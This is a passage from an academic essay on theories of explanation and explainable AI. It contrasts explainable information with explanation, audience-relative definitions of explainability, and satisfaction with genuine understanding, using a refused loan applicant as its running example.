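Kindness can also tempt people to give false explanations. *Empathy in Explanation* (2025) extends this kind of model to the listener's feelings and tests it by asking people to play a doctor explaining something to a patient. An explanation that blames the patient's own actions may cause guilt, while one that absolves the patient may bring relief. If the model counts relief as a reward, a false explanation may score higher than a true one.

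The simplest remedy is to require explanations to be true. Páez, in *Explanation, Understanding, and Belief Revision*, holds that inquirers want explanations that are both accurate and valuable to them. Faye rejects the requirement, arguing that most scientific hypotheses turn out to be false, though scientists accepted them as explanations at the time. Faye also describes how Max Planck and Albert Einstein each worked out a way to fit the laws of heat with special relativity. Textbooks repeated their treatment for decades, until physicists in the 1960s found it unsatisfactory. Faye thinks Planck's and Einstein's reputations helped it survive. But this episode is evidence about what persuades people. Hempel and Oppenheim would say that physicists had mistaken a false account for an explanation, which seems a natural way to describe it.

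It is harder to say how strictly to require truth. Páez discusses an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a heavy smoker dies of lung cancer. If a true explanation had to state the exact probability of his death, it would be false unless it allowed for cosmic radiation from Alpha Centauri. It seems enough to require that whatever the explanation does say is true. Even this may be too strict for science, since Potochnik and others think that explanations can benefit from idealisations, such as treating a pendulum as if there were no air. Requiring truth also doesn't rule out the explanation that cites the birth control pills, because the man really did take them.

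Requiring an explanation to cite a cause deals with the pills and with David's symptom. It excludes the husband's story, which is about a cause, only if the cause also has to be real. The requirement therefore has to include both causation and truth, as the phrase "actual cause" does. Harding and colleagues could easily require their speaker to choose only among true messages. If the child could not follow any true account of her toothache, we would then say that the story about worms helped her but did not explain the pain. The main drawback is that some explanations do not seem to be causal, such as those that appeal to a rule, the meaning of a word or a mathematical proof. Harding and colleagues think their formalism could cover other kinds of dependence but have not yet worked this out.

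The last way to repair the view is to ask what would change an ideal hearer. A hearer who knew the relevant facts would not believe the story about the bus, and one who understood human reproduction would not accept the pills. But these hearers get the right answer because they know what is true and what causes what, so the view still depends on truth and causation. The ideal hearer also cannot be too well informed. Potochnik mentions Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the complete state of the universe and all its laws. People find explanations useful partly because, unlike the demon, they cannot keep track of everything.

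Páez looks for a middle way, using a distinction that Michael Friedman drew in 1974. A concept can involve people's beliefs without varying from one individual to the next, so there may be a kind of scientific understanding that is the same for a large class of people. In Páez's version, researchers judge together how credible and valuable a proposed explanation is. This works best for people with similar training and aims. A bank might likewise test its page on a typical customer. If typical customers know what a credit inquiry is, the page will pass even though Mary doesn't understand it.

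## Why explainable information may not be an explanation

A page that works for the bank's typical customer still gives Mary three numbers she can do little with. The numbers are accurate, and somebody could use them to explain the refusal to her. Sovrano and Vitali consider the numbers explainable information, but not yet an explanation. They and several co-authors defended this distinction in papers from 2021 to 2023, and they want engineers to treat producing the information and using it to explain as separate jobs.

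### From different needs to different explanations

Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, define explainability as "the potential of information to be used for explaining". They argue, in only a few sentences, that explainability differs from explaining whenever explaining is a pragmatic act, by which they mean one that the explainer tailors to a particular user. Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

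1. Explaining something to people means meeting their needs.
2. People's needs differ, so an explainer has to select and arrange the same information differently for different people.
3. What a person receives after this selection and arrangement is that person's explanation.
4. So the information the explainer started with is not the explanation.

Steps 2 and 3 show that the starting information cannot be identical to all the different explanations made from it, but they don't rule out that it is also an explanation. Similarly, a novel is still a novel after an editor makes a children's version and a student's abridgement from it. The argument needs a stronger first premise, that nothing is an explanation for a person unless it already meets that person's needs.

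Even with that premise, the information may happen to suit someone as it stands. The bank's page is already an explanation for the mortgage broker but only explainable information for Mary, so the argument does not divide texts into two kinds. Sovrano and Vitali (2023) come close to this more modest conclusion when they write that on some theories not every combination of explainable information qualifies as an explanation.

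Achinstein, whose theory they build on, would not accept the stronger premise. On his account, the consultant who baffled his patient did explain the change of medicine, and the patient's needs affect only how good the explanation was. Achinstein would still distinguish the words on the bank's page from an explanation, because the same words can belong to different types of act. That reason does not depend on rearranging the words for different people.

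### Five theories with two definitions each

Sovrano and colleagues think that most philosophical theories of explanation contain the distinction. They take five traditions from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy and give each a pair of definitions. Four of these are the traditions of Salmon, van Fraassen, Achinstein, and Holland and his colleagues. The other is associated with the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, for whom explaining is part of finding out what is true, and a successful explanation makes a person's beliefs as a whole more coherent. In simplified wording, the definitions are these:

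| Theory | An explanation is ... | Explainable information can ... |
|---|---|---|
| Causal realism (Salmon) | a description of chains of causes and effects | fully describe causes and effects |
| Constructive empiricism (van Fraassen) | contrastive information that answers a why-question and lets one calculate how probable an event is, given background assumptions | answer contrastive why-questions |
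| Ordinary language philosophy (Achinstein) | an answer to a question of any kind, given with the intention of producing understanding | answer questions about the relevant aspects, in an illocutionary way |
| Cognitive science (Holland and colleagues) | information that repairs someone's mental model after a failed prediction | repair such failures |
| Naturalism and scientific realism (Sellars) | information that makes a whole system of beliefs more coherent | increase understanding, for example by answering particular questions |

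The third column mostly repeats the second with "can" added. This is true even of causal realism, although Sovrano and colleagues exempt it from the distinction because they consider it the only one of the five theories that is not pragmatic. Its entry in that column also includes the word "fully", which would make it harder to possess explainable information about a car crash than to explain the crash, since nobody who explains a crash describes its causes fully.

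In 2023 Sovrano and Vitali widened the exemption by restating the argument in Austin's terms, so that explainability differs from explaining on any theory that treats explaining as more than a locutionary act. They class van Fraassen's theory as locutionary, along with Hempel's and Salmon's, which makes it exempt, although it was not exempt in the 2021 survey. In their paper on an objective metric, they also call his theory locutionary but still exempt only causal realism.

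Neither version describes van Fraassen's view quite accurately. He does not require an answer to satisfy anyone, so the first premise does not apply to him. He still distinguishes explanation from information, but only by its dependence on a question. His omniscient being has all the information there is but no explanations, because nobody has asked it anything.

Information can fall short of being an explanation even on Hempel's model, which is audience-independent. A physics textbook may state how glass and mercury expand, and a laboratory notebook may record that someone plunged a thermometer into hot water. Together they contain what one needs to explain why the mercury dropped, but on Hempel's model nobody has the explanation until somebody derives the drop from the combined statements. That derivation is the same for every reader, so the distinction between explainable information and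 explanation does not by itself count in favour of an explainee-centred theory.

### Too short for everyone, or too long to search

The practical case for the distinction is stronger. Sovrano, Vitali and Palmirani (2021), in *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining*, criticise software that gives every user the same output, which they call a one-size-fits-all explanation. When the subject is complicated, a short output omits details that some users need, while one that covers every user's needs makes each of them search through hundreds or thousands of mostly irrelevant items. Simple subjects avoid this problem, but people need less help with them. Sovrano (2023), in *How to explain*, adds that the few facts a reader needs may be scattered across hundreds of pages.

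Sovrano and colleagues compare the long version to the security cameras outside a bank. The cameras record hundreds of hours of video clear enough to identify thousands of passers-by, but a detective wants only the three seconds in which a suspect walks past. The relevant three seconds depend on whether the detective is looking for the robber, an accomplice or a witness, which may become clear only as the investigation proceeds. The cameras therefore cannot select the footage in advance. Sovrano and colleagues argue that, similarly, a system that explains decisions cannot determine beforehand what a user wants the explanation for.

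They call this an instance of "computational irreducibility", which usually means that nobody can find out how a process will end without going through its steps. That seems too strong here, because a bank can predict fairly well what most refused applicants will want to know. A long document with a good summary and an index would also avoid both halves of the dilemma. But an index works by letting different readers take different routes through the same material, which is close to what Sovrano and colleagues recommend.

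Sovrano and Vitali's design has three parts. The first turns raw data and processes into explainable information, which is the usual work of explainable AI (XAI). The second, which they call "explanatory AI" (YAI), selects and arranges this information for a user. The third is the on-screen interface. Only the second has to adapt its content to the user, so engineers would not need to rebuild the whole system for each new audience. They use the term "explanatory space" for all the accounts the system could give, and a single explanation is a path through that space. They say that no single overview in the space has to suit a particular user, because the user adapts the explanation by choosing the sequence.

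In one example, Giulio asks to have his 14-year-old son Marco's WhatsApp profile removed, and an automated system rejects the request. European data-protection law lets people consent to such services without a parent from the age of 16, but allows countries to lower the limit, and Italy has lowered it to 14. The tool shows Giulio the rules behind the decision, and he can open whichever links he likes to learn more about each rule and why one overrides another.

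Arranging the rules does not make them correct. In the example, the Italian exception lets children *under* 14 consent, which reverses the law the paper just described. This is presumably a mistake, but Giulio could follow every link without noticing it.

It is also unclear who is explaining. Giulio selects and arranges the information himself, as Sovrano and colleagues intend, because they want the narrator and the reader to be the same person. But if an explanation is the result of selecting and arranging information, the tool has given Giulio only better-organised explainable information, and he has explained the decision to himself.

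He can do that only if he knows what to open. Sovrano and Vitali illustrate this problem with a university lecture. Students who know nothing about a subject have no questions to ask, so the professor begins with an overview that answers the questions they would have asked had they known more. Sovrano and Vitali want software to do the same. A line on Mary's page explaining what a credit inquiry is would answer one such question.

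*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) also uses the name "Explanatory AI", for systems that aim to help people understand a recommendation and that can use language models to discuss it with them. The paper draws on interviews with six nursing staff in German home care and six AI experts. In its opening example, software recommends a change of dose and supports it with scores such as +0.12 for the patient's age and +0.15 for kidney function, but clinical staff need to know why the change makes medical sense. The paper therefore replaces the question "How did the algorithm decide?" with "Why does this make sense?" It also favours dialogue over static output, plausibility in context over exhaustive detail about the algorithm, and explanations adapted to each user and given at a pace people can absorb.

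But replacing the question changes what is being explained, as well as how it is presented. A higher dose might make good medical sense for a reason the software did not use in its calculation. Giving that reason would explain why the dose is suitable, but not why the software recommended it. Meske and colleagues recognise this risk and ask how designers can keep such explanations faithful.

### One file and three explanations

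Mary's case shows how much selection an explanation requires. Suppose the bank's file on the refusal contains her three values and the values needed, the rating of "Bad", the records of three earlier customers with similar histories who all defaulted, a glossary of credit terms, the version of the network in use, a description of the applications it learned from, and the refusal rates for different groups of applicants. Mary, a loan officer and an auditor could each receive an accurate explanation made from this file.

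| Reader | What the reader has to decide | What the explanation uses, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Mary | Whether and when to apply again | Her three shortfalls; what an inquiry is; which of the shortfalls will disappear if she waits |
| Loan officer | Whether to uphold the refusal | The rating; the three similar customers who defaulted; how Mary's record differs from theirs |
| Auditor | Whether the bank treats applicants consistently | The network's version and training data; refusal rates for comparable applicants in different groups; Mary's values, so that the auditor can run her case again |

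Giving all three people the whole file would serve none of them well, but they are also asking different questions. Mary asks why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the officer asks why anyone should trust the rating, and the auditor asks whether the bank applied the same standard to everybody. In van Fraassen's theory, different questions already have different answers, so the example does not show that an explanation depends on anything about the explainee beyond the question.

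The broker is a better test, because the broker and Mary differ only in what they know. Someone who thinks explanation doesn't depend on its audience can accept that the bank has more work to do for Mary, but call that work presentation. On this view, the bank has explained the refusal to both of them but presented the explanation badly to Mary. Erasmus and colleagues would say that Mary's explanation still needs interpreting. Sovrano and colleagues partly invite this reply by describing their proposal as separating a system's "presentation logic" from its "application logic".

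The reply works well for order, wording and emphasis, but less well for missing facts. Sovrano and Vitali say that the output of explanation software needs to be reorganised and also enriched with information from beyond the individual computation. Rearranging Mary's three numbers would not tell her what an inquiry is. The audience-independent theorist would have to say that a definition of "inquiry" answers a further question, which the page was not meant to answer.

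Both sides can then agree about what Mary lacks and what the bank should add, but they still disagree about whether the bank has already explained its decision. This disagreement matters if the bank has promised or owes her an explanation.

### An awkward word and some borrowed criteria

In ordinary English, an explainable decision is one that somebody can explain, so "explainable information" ought to mean information that somebody can explain. Sovrano and Vitali mean something closer to what Railton and Lewis called explanatory information, but they use "explainable" inconsistently. The abstract of *Making Things Explainable vs Explaining* describes explainability as "something that can be explained", and the paper later identifies "explainable data and processes" with the explanandum, the thing being explained. The 2021 survey instead treats explainability as the potential of information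 to explain other things.

The two meanings may not apply to the same thing. The bank's refusal of Mary is explainable, in the ordinary sense, partly because of facts about credit inquiries that appear nowhere in the network. A printout of the network's weights may be easy to explain, as a list of numbers that training adjusted, but would explain very little to Mary.

Sovrano and colleagues use the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's account of explication to judge when information is good enough to explain with. Explication means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. Zoologists did this when they replaced the everyday idea of a fish, which once included whales, with a concept that excludes them. Carnap thought the new concept should be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and, less importantly, simple.

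Sovrano and colleagues adapt the three main criteria to information. They measure similarity by how many relevant aspects of the explanandum the information covers, and in how much detail. Exactness means that the information is clear and pertinent, whether or not it is true. Fruitfulness is how far people can use the information in explanations. These ideas later shaped the Degree of Explainability (DoX), a score for texts.

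Explication, however, is different from explanation. In explication, a new concept has to resemble the old one because it replaces it. An explanation doesn't replace what it explains, so it need not resemble it. For example, a cold can explain a sore throat without resembling it. It is sensible to want information to cover many aspects of something, but that is not what Carnap meant by similarity.

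The difference matters most for truth. Sovrano and Vitali infer that explainability and truth are separate properties because truth is missing from Carnap's list. They add that some good scientific explanations turned out to be false. But Carnap omitted truth because he held that, strictly speaking, it makes no sense to ask whether an explication is right or wrong, only whether it is satisfactory. That reason doesn't apply to a statement such as "Mary's last credit inquiry was this month", which can be true or false. The case for separating explainability from truth therefore depends on the false explanations in science, and Hempel and Oppenheim would say these were never explanations.

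### Explainable to whom, and for what

Sovrano and Vitali treat explainability as a property that information has before anyone fits it to an audience, but Nyrup and Robinson think explainability itself depends on the audience. They start from the view that a good explanation gives people understanding, which they take to be an ability to draw inferences. Someone may learn from a textbook that programs are stored on a hard disk and that overheating damages components. If they cannot work out that a computer has stopped because its disk is broken, we would hesitate to say they understand computers.

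Which inferences matter depends on the purpose. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, Mo says he understands his fridge, meaning that he can use it to keep food fresh. When it breaks, he says he doesn't understand it and wishes Jill were there, because she could repair it. Mo knows as much about the fridge as he did before, but the purpose has changed from using it to repairing it.

Explanatory pragmatism holds that, in a context C, a phenomenon P is explainable by an explainer S to an audience A to the extent that S can give A information that lets A draw the inferences about P needed for the purposes that matter in C.

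- **P** is whatever needs explaining, such as a model, a whole system or the refusal of Mary's loan.
- **S** is the explainer, who may be a person, a person with a software tool, or a fully automated program.
- **A** is the audience, whose knowledge and abilities affect what information will help.
- **C** is the conversation in which somebody claims that P is or is not explainable. It determines which purposes count.

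The last variable refers to the purposes of the people discussing explainability, who may not include the audience. Suppose the bank's managers want Mary to accept the refusal, while a regulator wants her to be able to contest it. The same page might make the refusal explainable to Mary for the managers' purpose but not for the regulator's. Nyrup and Robinson consider this an advantage over theories that begin from what an audience wants, because it lets people argue about what the audience *should* be able to do. For example, Mary may have no wish to contest a decision simply because she doesn't know she can.

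To apply the definition, they suggest asking who needs the explanation and why, what inferences that audience must be able to draw, what information it needs to draw them, and who should supply it. Simplifying the system so that less of it needs explaining, or training the audience, may work better than providing more information.

Under this definition, it makes no sense to say how explainable information is without naming an audience and a purpose. Sovrano and Vitali could answer that information is explainable if somebody could use it to explain something to someone. Almost all information would then qualify, since a patient enough engineer might learn something even from a model's printed weights. To avoid this, we have to choose in advance which questions the information should answer, and that choice already reflects what some people want to know.

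Nyrup and Robinson test the idea on a model from a Beijing military hospital that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months. The model was right 88 per cent of the time on outside data. It is a simple linear function of nine clinical and brain-scan features, and its developers called it interpretable. Nyrup and Robinson agree that it is interpretable for researchers who want to compare it with other work on the brain, but they think it is less explainable to a doctor deciding whether to use it in a new hospital with a different population. One of the brain networks it relies on also varies with childhood poverty, depression and antidepressants, among other things, and nobody knows how much such differences would affect the predictions. A doctor at the bedside also has difficulty judging how much weight to give the prediction if, say, a blood test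 suggests the opposite.

All three cases involve the same model and the same available information, and two also share an audience. This is good evidence that calling a model explainable, without saying for what, leaves out something important. It also shows that the obstacle may be a gap in scientific knowledge, which no explainer could fill by arranging the existing information more skilfully.

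### Obstacles to explaining a system

Explanations can fail for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Nyrup and Robinson describe five obstacles:

- **Secrecy.** The explainer may be unwilling or forbidden to share the information, for example because a bank treats its network as a trade secret.
- **Technical literacy.** The audience may not know the vocabulary. Mary's trouble with "inquiry" is of this kind, although the term comes from lending and not from machine learning.
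- **Complexity.** The audience may understand each piece of information but be unable to reason with so many at once. In a large network there may be no simple rule for whether raising one input makes a refusal more or less likely.
- **Poor semantic mapping.** The audience may be unable to connect what happens in the model with anything they recognise in the world.
- **Missing domain knowledge.** The audience may recognise what the model responds to but not know enough about the world to see why it matters.

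They illustrate the difference between the last two with an imaginary system that predicts traffic jams from camera images. Its rule is that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam at junction J58 more likely. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule corresponds to nothing people recognise, so the semantic mapping is poor. If the pixels show a car park on the other side of the city, people know what they are looking at but cannot tell how it affects the junction. If the pixels show the turning onto a main road that leads to J58, the prediction makes sense, and people can work out that it may become unreliable when roadworks divert the traffic.

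Sovrano and Vitali propose selecting and arranging information, which would help most with complexity, and enriching it, which would help with vocabulary and background. Neither proposal helps if the bank is keeping the relevant facts secret.

### Astrology at a patient's bedside

A definition that depends so heavily on purposes may seem to let anything count as a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson adapt Kitcher and Salmon's astrology example to test this. An AI system predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the patient's relatives ask why. They believe in astrology, and the conversation's only relevant purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not. Information about the stars might serve this purpose very well.

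Nyrup and Robinson accept that astrology would be a good explanation if the only purpose were to provide a coherent story. They compare "good explanation" to "big". Something 18 centimetres long is big for an insect and small for a person, but once we know which standard applies, whether it is big is objective. They also doubt that a coherent story would ever be the only purpose, because people nearly always want the story to be true as well, and astrology does not help with that.

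If somebody insists that a comforting story is enough, critics can challenge the purpose it serves. Doctors have a duty to tell patients and their families the truth, and giving them only a story may be paternalistic or manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson think this is a stronger criticism than saying that astrology never explains anything. They also want to allow for the view that a meaningful story should sometimes come first, for instance when a patient is dying.

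This is a good reply when people discuss the purposes openly, but it is less reassuring when the people who choose the purposes benefit from a false account. If the bank's managers care only about reducing complaints, a soothing falsehood could make the refusal highly explainable to Mary by their standard, and she has no chance to propose a different one. A regulator could object to the managers' purpose. Hempel could object more simply that a false account explains nothing. Adding a requirement of truth to the definition would change little in practice for Nyrup and Robinson, since they think truth almost always matters anyway, but they would lose the flexibility they want for the dying patient.

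### Defining explainability for a target group

Software engineers draw a similar distinction for a different reason. They have to specify what a system must do before they build it, so they need a definition of explainability that they can check a system against. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) begins with a satellite navigation system that takes a driver off the motorway and straight back onto it at the next junction. The system has received a radio message about an accident on the stretch it avoided. The log of such messages might explain the route to an engineer, but it is too long and technical for an ordinary driver. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident might be enough for the driver.

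Bohlender and Köhl distinguish information from its representation. By their definition, information is always true, and it is the same for everyone. A representation of it, such as a log or a symbol, is an explanation for a target group if processing it makes any representative member of the group understand the explanandum, the thing being explained. For example, a spoken message is not an explanation for a deaf driver. A system is explainable to a group if someone or something can produce such an explanation, such as the system itself, another program or a human expert.

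Bohlender and Köhl's version of the distinction avoids two problems in Sovrano and Vitali's. "Explainable" describes the system, as it does in ordinary English, and an explanation must contain true information, which excludes astrology. They also insist that feeling one has understood is not enough. They admit that "understanding" remains vague, and leave psychologists and other specialists to define it precisely for each group.

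Köhl and several other colleagues developed the definition later in 2019. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) restates it as requiring that an explanation make any representative of the target group understand the explanandum with respect to some aspect, when that person processes the explanation in a given context. This definition includes most of what Nyrup and Robinson's does, but it is all or nothing, whereas theirs allows degrees, and it leaves out what the group needs the understanding for.

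Leue and colleagues prefer to say that an explanation *contributes* to understanding, because people often need several exchanges before they understand something. This fits how people converse, but it makes the standard for an explanation much easier to meet. The bank's page surely contributes to Mary's understanding, since she now knows which three factors counted against her. By this definition, the page would already be an explanation for someone like her, and explainable information would differ little from explanation. Leue and colleagues also propose including the goodness and correctness of explanations in the definition, which would raise the standard again.

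For engineers, naming the audience mainly helps to make a requirement specific enough to check. *Elicitation and Documentation of Explainability Requirements* describes a sentence template that Köhl and colleagues devised for this purpose, with slots for the target group and the context. According to *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a requirement should also state the form of the explanation, its level of detail and how to verify that the system has met the requirement. "The credit system shall be explainable" would fail this standard, but "A refused applicant with no knowledge of lending shall be able to say, after reading the letter, which factors would improve with time" might pass.

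Langer and colleagues (2021) also consider why people want to understand a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a paper on the construction industry, reports their view that explainable AI succeeds if it satisfies the desiderata of its stakeholders, who include everyone who operates, improves, deploys, regulates or is affected by a system. Each desideratum has a substantial side and an epistemic side. If an auditor wants the bank's system to be fair, the substantial side is that the system is fair, and the epistemic side is that the auditor can tell whether it is. An explanation that reveals unfair treatment would satisfy the epistemic side while showing that the substantial side is not satisfied. Judging explanations by whether people end up pleased with the system would therefore penalise some of the most useful ones.

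### Interpreting before explaining

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026) distinguishes interpreting, which is making sense of information one has received, from explaining, which is giving an account to someone else. An analyst interprets evidence about a system and explains it to a recipient, who then has to interpret the explanation. Erasmus and colleagues place interpretation after an explanation, while Zhong places it both before and after.

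In Zhong's framework, software may gather evidence by examining the data, the model and its outputs, and by running additional tests. A last step, called aggregation, selects some of the resulting claims and puts them into words for the recipient. The audience affects only this step, so for a given question and context, the evidence is the same for every reader. Aggregation may not quietly add new claims, and each claim comes with a record of its source, assumptions and limitations.

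This keeps much of what Sovrano and Vitali wanted from their division of labour and adds a check on the explainer. The loan officer and the auditor may receive very different accounts, but anyone can trace both to the same evidence. Zhong still defines explainability relative to an audience, so one can hold that explainability depends on the audience without letting the audience decide what the evidence is.

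The division is less clear when the recipient replies. If Mary reads the page and asks how to avoid another inquiry, she has changed the question, and the software has to look for evidence again. Zhong observes that software can have a complete record of how it found a counterfactual and still lack evidence that the person could bring the change about. Mary's page has this fault because the tool can show how it arrived at 89 per cent for accounts never behind on payments, but has no evidence about how she could reach that figure.

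## Whether a satisfied explainee has understood

Suppose the bank adds a paragraph about credit inquiries to Mary's page, then sends her a survey asking whether the explanation met her needs, and she ticks "very satisfied". The bank would probably count this as a success, but if a customer can be satisfied without understanding, the survey may not show whether the page explained anything. Researchers who evaluate explanations of AI systems often ask people similar questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) lists satisfaction as only one of several things that researchers measure, along with trust, people's mental models and how well they perform a task.

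### Five things a survey can run together

To be satisfied with an explanation is to judge that it has met one's need. To have a sense of understanding is to feel that something has become clear. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that this feeling is not understanding. Like Nyrup and Robinson, he takes understanding a thing to be an ability to draw correct inferences about it, including inferences about what would have happened if something had been different. People show this ability by controlling the thing, predicting what it will do or explaining it to others. Doing better at a task and believing the truth are different again, and the bank would have to check for each of the five in its own way:

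| What Mary might have | How the bank could check | What she might still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ask whether the page met her need | Any grasp of the refusal, if she was pleased only because the letter was polite |
| A sense of understanding | Ask how well she understands the refusal | The understanding she thinks she has |
| The ability to draw inferences | Ask whether waiting a year would bring all three values up to the required level | Satisfaction, if she thinks the bank should ignore credit inquiries |
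| Better performance at a task | See whether her next application succeeds | Understanding, if a broker told her exactly what to do |
| True beliefs | Ask her to state the three factors | The ability to use them, if she has only memorised them |

Waiting alone will not help Mary, because it will not raise the percentage of her accounts that were never behind on payments. She could recite all three values, feel that they made sense and still get the question about waiting wrong.

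People can also learn something that improves their performance without feeling that they have understood anything. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, describes experiments in which people heard several speakers read words aloud over several days, then had to pick out those words from a new spoken list. They were faster and more accurate when the same speaker read the word both times, although they had not noticed that they were learning voices. Trout counts this sensitivity as a form of understanding, which seems generous, since the listeners could not have explained anything about the voices.

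The ability to draw inferences also neither requires true beliefs nor follows from having them. Astronomers used Ptolemy's model, which put the earth at the centre, to predict the positions of the planets fairly well for centuries. A student who has only memorised the correct model might not be able to predict them at all.

### Trout's case against the feeling

Trout criticizes the habit of accepting an explanation because it "feels right". Alchemists surely had this feeling, he says, and so did the physician Galen when he traced melancholy to black bile. He argues that the feeling is a kind of confidence, and that two well-known biases help produce it.

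One is hindsight. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their estimates. People tended to remember having been closer to the truth than they were, and after three to six months 84 per cent showed the bias. Explanations also usually come after the event, so Trout thinks people who already know an outcome will too easily believe they see why it had to happen.

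The other bias is overconfidence. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people about the most frequent causes of death in the United States and had them state the odds that their answers were right. Odds of 100 to 1 amount to 99 per cent certainty, but people who gave those odds were right only 73 per cent of the time. People who gave odds between 10,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 were still wrong at least one time in ten. Trout adds that physicists, economists and demographers are overconfident about their own subjects.

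Trout worries that people stop looking for explanations once they feel they understand. Someone who feels that a plane crash makes sense will not search for other causes, even if the explanation is wrong.

This evidence is indirect, because people who guess a cause of death or forecast a diplomatic visit are not judging an explanation. Ylikoski points out that Trout cites no studies of how people assess explanations, and that critics have since questioned the methods behind the general finding of overconfidence. The historical examples are also inconclusive. Trout acknowledges that Darwin found natural selection satisfying and that Copernicus felt sure of his sun-centered theory. To know how reliable the feeling is, we would need to know how often it has accompanied true explanations as well as false ones, and a list of famous mistakes doesn't include the true ones.

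### De Regt's reply

The philosopher Henk de Regt replied to Trout in *Making Sense of Understanding* (2004), arguing that understanding matters for scientific knowledge. He thinks skill is what matters, not the feeling of understanding. In a later essay, quoted in *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (de Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009), he writes that "the phenomenology of understanding has no epistemic function".

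De Regt's argument uses an example from Trout. Trout says that, in one sense, I understand why planes fly if I know Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of air to its pressure, along with facts such as the plane's weight and wing area. De Regt replies that someone could know all this and still be unable to use it to explain why the plane flies. He says they must also be able to construct the argument that connects the principle to the plane's flight. On his account, a theory is intelligible to scientists if it has features that help them use it in this way. One sign of intelligibility is that they can see roughly what follows from the theory without exact calculations.

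In *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2005), Trout replied that de Regt had fundamentally misinterpreted him, and that he had attacked counterfeit understanding, not genuine understanding. Newman (2012), in *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding*, lists Trout's conditions for genuine understanding: the person's belief must be at least approximately true, the person must have enough relevant background knowledge, and a reliable process must have produced the belief. None of these conditions involves a feeling, so Trout and de Regt agree that a satisfied person may have understood nothing.

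Newman thinks both accounts fail. A novice can meet Trout's conditions by memorising the law of refraction, the path of light through raindrops and the fact that a rainbow results, without seeing why the rainbow follows. De Regt's demand is too strong, because someone can follow an account of how air holds up a plane without being able to derive anything from it. In Newman's theory, people come to understand when they make the right causal and logical inferences as they take in an explanation, and so build a mental model of it.

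The objection to Trout is convincing, but the one to de Regt would work only if his test required difficult derivations, and it requires much less. If a passenger has followed the account of lift but cannot say whether slowing down makes it harder for the plane to stay up, she has probably not understood the account.

Trout and de Regt also disagree about whether understanding requires truth. In Trout's view, Joseph Priestley did not understand combustion, because his theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston was not even approximately true. In *Scientific understanding* (2015), de Regt holds that the crucial condition is intelligibility rather than truth, so scientists can understand phenomena through idealised or fictional models. He still requires an explanation to fit the evidence. A bank that followed Trout would have to check that Mary's beliefs about the refusal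 were true, while one that followed de Regt might accept a simplified picture that let her predict what the bank would do.

Two contributors to the volume edited by de Regt and colleagues defend the feeling of understanding. Peter Lipton suggests that scientists use it to help them choose between explanations, although he says that understanding is a form of knowledge and the feeling is not. Stephen Grimm thinks the feeling is reliable if the person's background beliefs are accurate, because people feel they understand something when it fits what they already believe. Grimm's condition explains why the feeling misled Galen, who believed in black bile. It would also make the mortgage broker's satisfaction better evidence of understanding than Mary's.

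### How well people think they understand a zip

Better evidence on explanations in particular comes from a series of experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. They called their finding the illusion of explanatory depth. Drawing on the descriptions by Ylikoski and in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, the main procedure went like this:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
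2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of these things worked, and then rated their original understanding again.
4. They tried to answer a question that required them to understand the mechanism, and gave another rating.
5. They read an expert's explanation and rated their original understanding one last time.

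Ratings fell sharply, and participants were often shocked at how little they knew. Other researchers have found the same illusion in children and in experts. But people judged much more accurately whether they knew a country's capital, the plot of a film or how to cook pasta. The illusion therefore isn't just general overconfidence, and people's ratings of their own knowledge can be good evidence in some areas.

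Keil suggested four reasons why mechanisms are different. When an object is in front of them, people can see how some of its parts fit together, and they mistake this for knowledge they carry in their heads. They may understand what a part does, for example that brakes stop a car, and assume they also know how it works. It is hard for them to test themselves when they don't know what a complete explanation would look like. And they rarely have to explain how things work, so they rarely find out that they can't.

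At least two of these apply to Mary. With the page in front of her, she can read the three values, and knowing that recent inquiries count against her may feel like knowing how inquiries work. If the bank asked her to explain the refusal to a friend without the page, she might lower her rating.

Participants rated what they already knew about zips, not an explanation they had just been given, so the experiments do not quite show that satisfied explainees have failed to understand. The expert's explanation made them more realistic about their earlier ignorance. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that an explanation can also have the opposite effect. Viewers who understand what they can see in an online video may assume that they also understand the underlying mechanism.

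It is also unclear what the falling ratings measure. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one phenomenon can expose the illusion of understanding an unrelated one. Someone who has just struggled to explain a zip may therefore lower their rating for earthquakes partly because they have become more modest, without having discovered any particular gap in their knowledge of earthquakes.

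Ylikoski suspects that scientists suffer from the illusion too, though he offers this as a hypothesis for others to test. Scientists have no expert's answer to compare with their own, they depend on colleagues whose work they cannot fully judge, and journals give them detailed instructions for presenting data but none for presenting explanations. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, asks whether all scientists must be under an illusion, given that every explanation leaves something out. A partial explanation misleads people about their understanding only if they take it to be complete, so Heck answers that scientists can avoid the illusion by treating their explanations as provisional and exposing them to possible failure, for example by registering predictions before collecting data.

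### Adding the brain to a bad explanation

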